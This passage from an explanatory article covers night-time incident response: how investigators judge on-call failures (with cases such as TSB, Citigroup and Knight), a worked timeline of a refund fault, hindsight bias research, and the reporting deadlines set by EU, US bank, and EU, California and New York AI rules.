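It is less certain that better assurance would have prevented the failure. The technical faults were mostly in the platform's configuration, capacity and code, and SABIS might have been just as confident in an updated letter as in the first. The PRA found only that Abarca's failings contributed to the disruption. Because he settled, no tribunal tested the PRA's reasoning.

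When a manager pays another company to monitor a system at night, a contract promising 24-hour cover is the equivalent of SABIS's letter. Reasonable steps would probably include asking for the actual rota, making a test call at 03:00, and reviewing the arrangement after any missed alert. If the company uses a subcontractor at weekends, the manager should also find out who checks the subcontractor.

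### What investigators ask

Published decisions on very different incidents cover much of the same ground.

| Question | Example |
|---|---|
| Did the firm know about the risk? | TSB's risk register listed instability caused by the move, and Abarca was the named owner of that risk |
| Had it arranged competent cover? | Citigroup handed monitoring to a desk that normally did other work |
| Did the alert reach somebody with authority? | Tesco Bank's staff emailed an inbox that nobody read at weekends |
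| Were there written, tested procedures? | Knight had none for this kind of incident, while Enbridge had a ten-minute rule that staff didn't follow |
| Did it act on earlier warnings? | The PRA had repeatedly told Citigroup that its trading controls were poor |
| Would a faster response have changed the outcome? | At Citigroup, a hard block would have prevented the trades altogether |

An investigator also has to check whether staff follow the procedures on an ordinary day. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders changed one order-size limit 985 times, or about 70 times a month, without the approval the firm's policy required. That is too often to blame on a few careless people.

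The last question affects how much of the loss an investigator attributes to a failing, but not whether there was one. A night monitor who sleeps through a false alert exposes the same weakness as one who sleeps through a real alert.

### A fault at 01:10 on a Saturday

Suppose that at 01:10 on a Saturday, a company's payment software starts paying some refunds twice. The company loses £3,000 a minute and can't recover the money. The alerting system pages the first on-call engineer, who doesn't answer, and then a second engineer, who stops the software.

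| Step | Time | Minutes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the fault to the first page | 01:10–01:14 | 4 | £12,000 |
| From the first page to the second engineer's page | 01:14–01:29 | 15 | £45,000 |
| From that page to the acknowledgement | 01:29–01:41 | 12 | £36,000 |
| From the acknowledgement to the stop | 01:41–01:52 | 11 | £33,000 |
| **Total** | | **42** | **£126,000** |

If the system had paged the second engineer after five minutes instead of 15, the engineer would have stopped the software ten minutes earlier and saved £30,000. This assumes the engineer would still have taken 12 minutes to acknowledge the page and 11 to stop the software.

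Other changes would have saved more. If the first engineer had answered at 01:19 and also taken 11 minutes, the software would have stopped at 01:30, saving £66,000. An automatic stop once losses reached £15,000 would have ended the incident at 01:15 and saved £111,000. These savings can't be added together, because a shorter re-paging interval saves nothing if the first engineer answers promptly.

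The investigator should also ask whether each change was worth making before anyone knew about this fault. Suppose the system pages an engineer 40 times a year, and eight of those pages are answered after five to 15 minutes. A five-minute interval would wake a second person unnecessarily those eight times, which would cost £800 a year at £100 each. If a fault like this one, with an unanswered first page, happens once in ten years, the shorter interval saves an average of £3,000 a year, so it was worth having even without knowing about Saturday's fault.

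### Was it the engineer's fault?

The most visible failure is that the first engineer didn't answer the page, but that may not be the engineer's fault. The rota might have had an old phone number, or the engineer might have been on call for two weeks without a break. Even a conscientious person will sometimes miss a page because of a flat battery or a weak signal. If one page in five goes unanswered, as in the earlier rota example, the company should expect missed pages and design for them.

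The other delays result mostly from decisions made during business hours. A manager chose the 15-minute interval, and the company decided not to install an automatic stop. The second engineer took 12 minutes, which is unsurprising for someone who was asleep. If getting permission to log in took up most of the next 11 minutes, that is also a design fault.

A useful check is the substitution test, which James Reason describes in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). The investigator asks whether another person with the same training and in the same situation might well have done the same thing. If so, replacing the individual won't prevent the next incident. An engineer who turned the phone off to avoid being woken would fail this test, but one who had no signal on the way home from a hospital visit probably wouldn't.

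An individual can still be responsible for a design fault. If the manager had received reports that three pages went unanswered in the previous year, leaving the interval at 15 minutes would be hard to justify. The PRA's case against Abarca similarly concerned what he did in the months before the failure. Because only the most junior people were awake on the night of the incident, investigators who look only at that night tend to focus on them.

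### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias makes an event seem more predictable to people who know that it happened. Baruch Fischhoff measured it in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). Participants read about a nineteenth-century war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Those who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, compared with 57% among those who had read that the British won. The average estimate for a Gurkha victory was 21% among those who didn't know the result and 38% among those who had read that the Gurkhas won.

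In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the result. They still overestimated how likely that result had been.

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked participants to consider whether a city should pay an operator to watch over a drawbridge in winter in case of a flood. Of those who considered this before any flood, 24% thought the risk justified the expense. Of those told that a flood had happened, 57% judged the city negligent for not paying. Warning people about hindsight bias made no significant difference.

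Knowing the outcome of a case influences even professional reviewers. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, asked 112 anaesthetists to review 21 cases. Each case had two versions that differed only in whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of reviewers who rated the care as appropriate fell by 31 percentage points.

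These experiments used short written cases, while a real investigator has months and far more evidence. More evidence might reduce the bias, but could also make it worse, because a warning is easier to find in the records when you know which one to look for.

Telling investigators to ignore the outcome clearly isn't enough. Several other methods are more promising:

- **Record what each person could see.** The second engineer's timeline should start with the message on the phone at 01:29, and leave out facts that emerged on Monday.
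- **Look for reasons why the incident might not have happened.** In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias* (1988), Arkes, Faust and colleagues found that neuropsychologists who had to give a reason for each possible diagnosis were less likely to show the bias.
- **Hide the outcome from some reviewers.** They could judge Saturday's decisions alongside those from ten nights when nothing went wrong.
- **Count earlier alerts of the same kind.** This shows how seriously a sensible person would have taken the latest one.

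The last method can change the verdict. Suppose the second engineer could have stopped all refunds at once, at a cost of £5,000 if the alert was false, but spent 11 minutes checking it first, and the delay cost £33,000. If only one in 50 such alerts had been real, the expected cost of checking was £660, so checking first was still the better decision. If more than about 13% had been real, the engineer should have stopped the refunds immediately.

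The evidence against Abarca meets these standards fairly well, because the letters containing the caveats were written before the move. But the outcome still affected his case. The PRA opened its investigation because the move failed, and it considered the disruption when setting the fine. It is unlikely to investigate managers who relied on equally weak letters before a successful launch.

### Fixed limits or a flexible standard?

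A fixed limit, such as California's 30 seconds for robotaxi hotlines, protects firms as well as the public. Because the limit is set beforehand, an investigator can't decide afterwards that a response should have been faster. Compliance is also easy to test, and a firm can't use its own thin staffing as an excuse.

The main objection to a fixed response time is that one limit can't suit every hazard, from a runaway trading algorithm to a duplicate €15 refund. Staff can also meet the limit without solving the problem, for example by acknowledging a page within five minutes and going back to sleep. If the limit is ten minutes, a firm that could easily respond in two may see no reason to do so.

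A flexible standard can take account of the hazard and the information available at the time, but hindsight is most likely to distort judgment when the standard is vague. Reviewers may consider a response slow if the alert was real, even if they would have called the same response "timely" had the alert been false.

A sensible compromise is for each firm to set its own limits in advance and record the reasons. Suppose the refund company had decided that it could bear a loss of £30,000 from one fault. It would have had ten minutes to stop the software, but it waited 15 minutes before paging the second engineer. An auditor could have found that problem before any incident. After an incident, the investigator can ask whether the limit was reasonable when the company set it and whether the company met it. Regulators would still have to challenge firms that choose generous limits for their own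 convenience.

### When does the reporting clock start?

Rules on reporting incidents to the authorities do use fixed limits, but the clocks start at different moments.

| Rule | Who reports | When the clock starts | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU financial resilience rules | Banks and other financial firms | When the firm classifies the incident as major | 4 hours, and no more than 24 hours after becoming aware of it |
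| US bank rule | Banks | When the bank determines that a serious enough incident has occurred | 36 hours |
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI | When the provider or, in some cases, the deployer becomes aware | 15 days, or less for some incidents |
| California AI law | Developers of the most advanced AI models | When the developer discovers the incident | 15 days |
| New York AI law, from 1 January 2027 | Developers of the most advanced AI models | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours |

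*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025), which supplements the Digital Operational Resilience Act, sets the EU's deadlines for financial firms to report incidents. If a deadline falls on a weekend or bank holiday, some firms can report by noon on the next working day. Banks, clearing houses, trading venues and other firms that EU cybersecurity law considers essential or important can't use this extension for their first two reports. National authorities can also withdraw it from other significant firms.

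Suppose the refund fault is serious enough to report. The second engineer learns of it at 01:41 on Saturday, and a manager classifies it as major at 09:00. An EU bank would have to report by 13:00 that day, while a small firm that qualifies for the extension would have until noon on Monday. A bank therefore needs someone working on Saturday who can classify an incident and submit the report.

Oddly, the 24-hour limit can give the bank more time to report if it classifies the incident late. If the bank classified the incident 23 hours after becoming aware of it, it would have one hour to report. If it took 25 hours, it would have four, because a late classification starts a new four-hour period. A firm that misses a deadline has to tell the regulator why.

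The OCC, Federal Reserve Board and FDIC's *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (2021) covers incidents that materially disrupt a US bank's services or are reasonably likely to, whether or not they involve an attack. The agencies expect a bank to take a reasonable time to determine whether an incident qualifies, and they give incidents outside business hours as an example of when this may take longer. The bank then has 36 hours to notify its regulator, so if it made the determination at 09:00 on Saturday, it would have until 21:00 on Sunday.

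Some banks and trade groups had asked for 48 or 72 hours, and one commenter wanted at least five business days for banks with less than $20 billion in assets. The agencies kept the 36-hour limit because a bank only has to send a simple notice by phone or email, without an analysis. They also don't generally expect to penalise a bank that reports an incident by mistake, so early reporting is fairly safe for a night manager who isn't sure.

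A company that provides services to banks must also notify its affected customers of disruptions lasting four hours or more. The proposal would have required it to tell at least two people at each bank, but commenters objected that small banks might not have two contacts. The final rule requires notice to a contact the bank has chosen. If a bank names one person and gives only an office phone number, it may not hear about a Friday night failure until Monday.

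### The clocks for AI incidents

The European Union's *Artificial intelligence act* (2024) requires providers to report a serious incident as soon as they establish that their system caused it, or that this is reasonably likely, with a maximum of 15 days. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* adds that the maximum is ten days if the incident may have caused a death, and two days for widespread infringements.

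Under the Commission's draft guidance, a deployer should tell the provider within 24 hours of identifying a serious incident, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). An office that is closed all weekend would struggle to meet that deadline if only its night security guard knew about the problem. The draft also limits duplicate reports. A bank would report most AI incidents under the financial rules, and only infringements of fundamental rights, such as discrimination, under the AI Act.

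The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* gives August 2026 as the start date for incident reporting. But A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the July 2026 amendments delayed the obligations for high-risk AI, so providers may not have to report until those obligations begin.

California and New York both give developers 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority after discovering that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither the copy of California's law on Counsel Stack nor the New York State Senate's *Reporting* includes an extension for weekends. CalMatters (2025) reports that California can fine developers up to $1 million for violating the safety frameworks they have to publish, which must cover how they respond to critical incidents.

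California's ordinary reporting limit is five times as long as New York's. If a developer determined at 09:00 on Saturday that a critical incident had occurred, New York would require a report by 09:00 on Tuesday, and California by the Sunday 15 days after that determination. New York's clock may also start earlier. If an engineer had read enough at 01:41 that Saturday to reasonably believe that a critical incident had occurred, the report would be due by 01:41 on Tuesday, even if the developer's managers hadn't reached a decision.

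### Is a firm aware of an alert that nobody has read?

An unread alert probably doesn't start most of these clocks. If the only evidence is a message on a sleeping engineer's phone, a bank hasn't determined anything, and it would be a stretch to say that a developer has discovered an incident or learned facts about it. "Becoming aware" is more open to argument, because a regulator could treat a firm as aware of what its own systems have recorded.

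EU data protection law similarly requires organisations to report personal data breaches within 72 hours of becoming aware of them. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification* treat an organisation as aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred, which normally requires a person to have looked at the evidence. But the board expects organisations to have measures that let them learn of breaches promptly, so an organisation can't safely avoid the deadline by leaving its alerts unread.

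An unread alert may delay the deadline for reporting an incident and still be evidence that the firm's oversight was inadequate. Knight's staff generally didn't read the 97 emails, but the SEC still considered them an opportunity to fix the problem before the market opened.

Suppose nobody had answered the 01:14 Saturday alert about the refunds, and staff first read it at 09:00 on Monday. An EU bank could argue that its 24 hours to report started on Monday morning. However, its first report must give the date and time of detection, and a later one must give when the incident occurred. If the bank gives the time of the alert as the time of detection, the regulator will see that almost 56 hours passed before anyone read it.

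A person who reads an alert and misunderstands it is in a weaker position. Under New York's law, the reporting period starts once the developer has learned enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so it may start when an engineer sees clear evidence at 02:00, even if the engineer dismisses it. Under the US bank rule, the 36 hours wouldn't start until the bank determined that an incident had occurred, although a regulator could question why that took so long. Firms should therefore record separately when the software raised an alert, when a person opened it, and when somebody decided what it meant.
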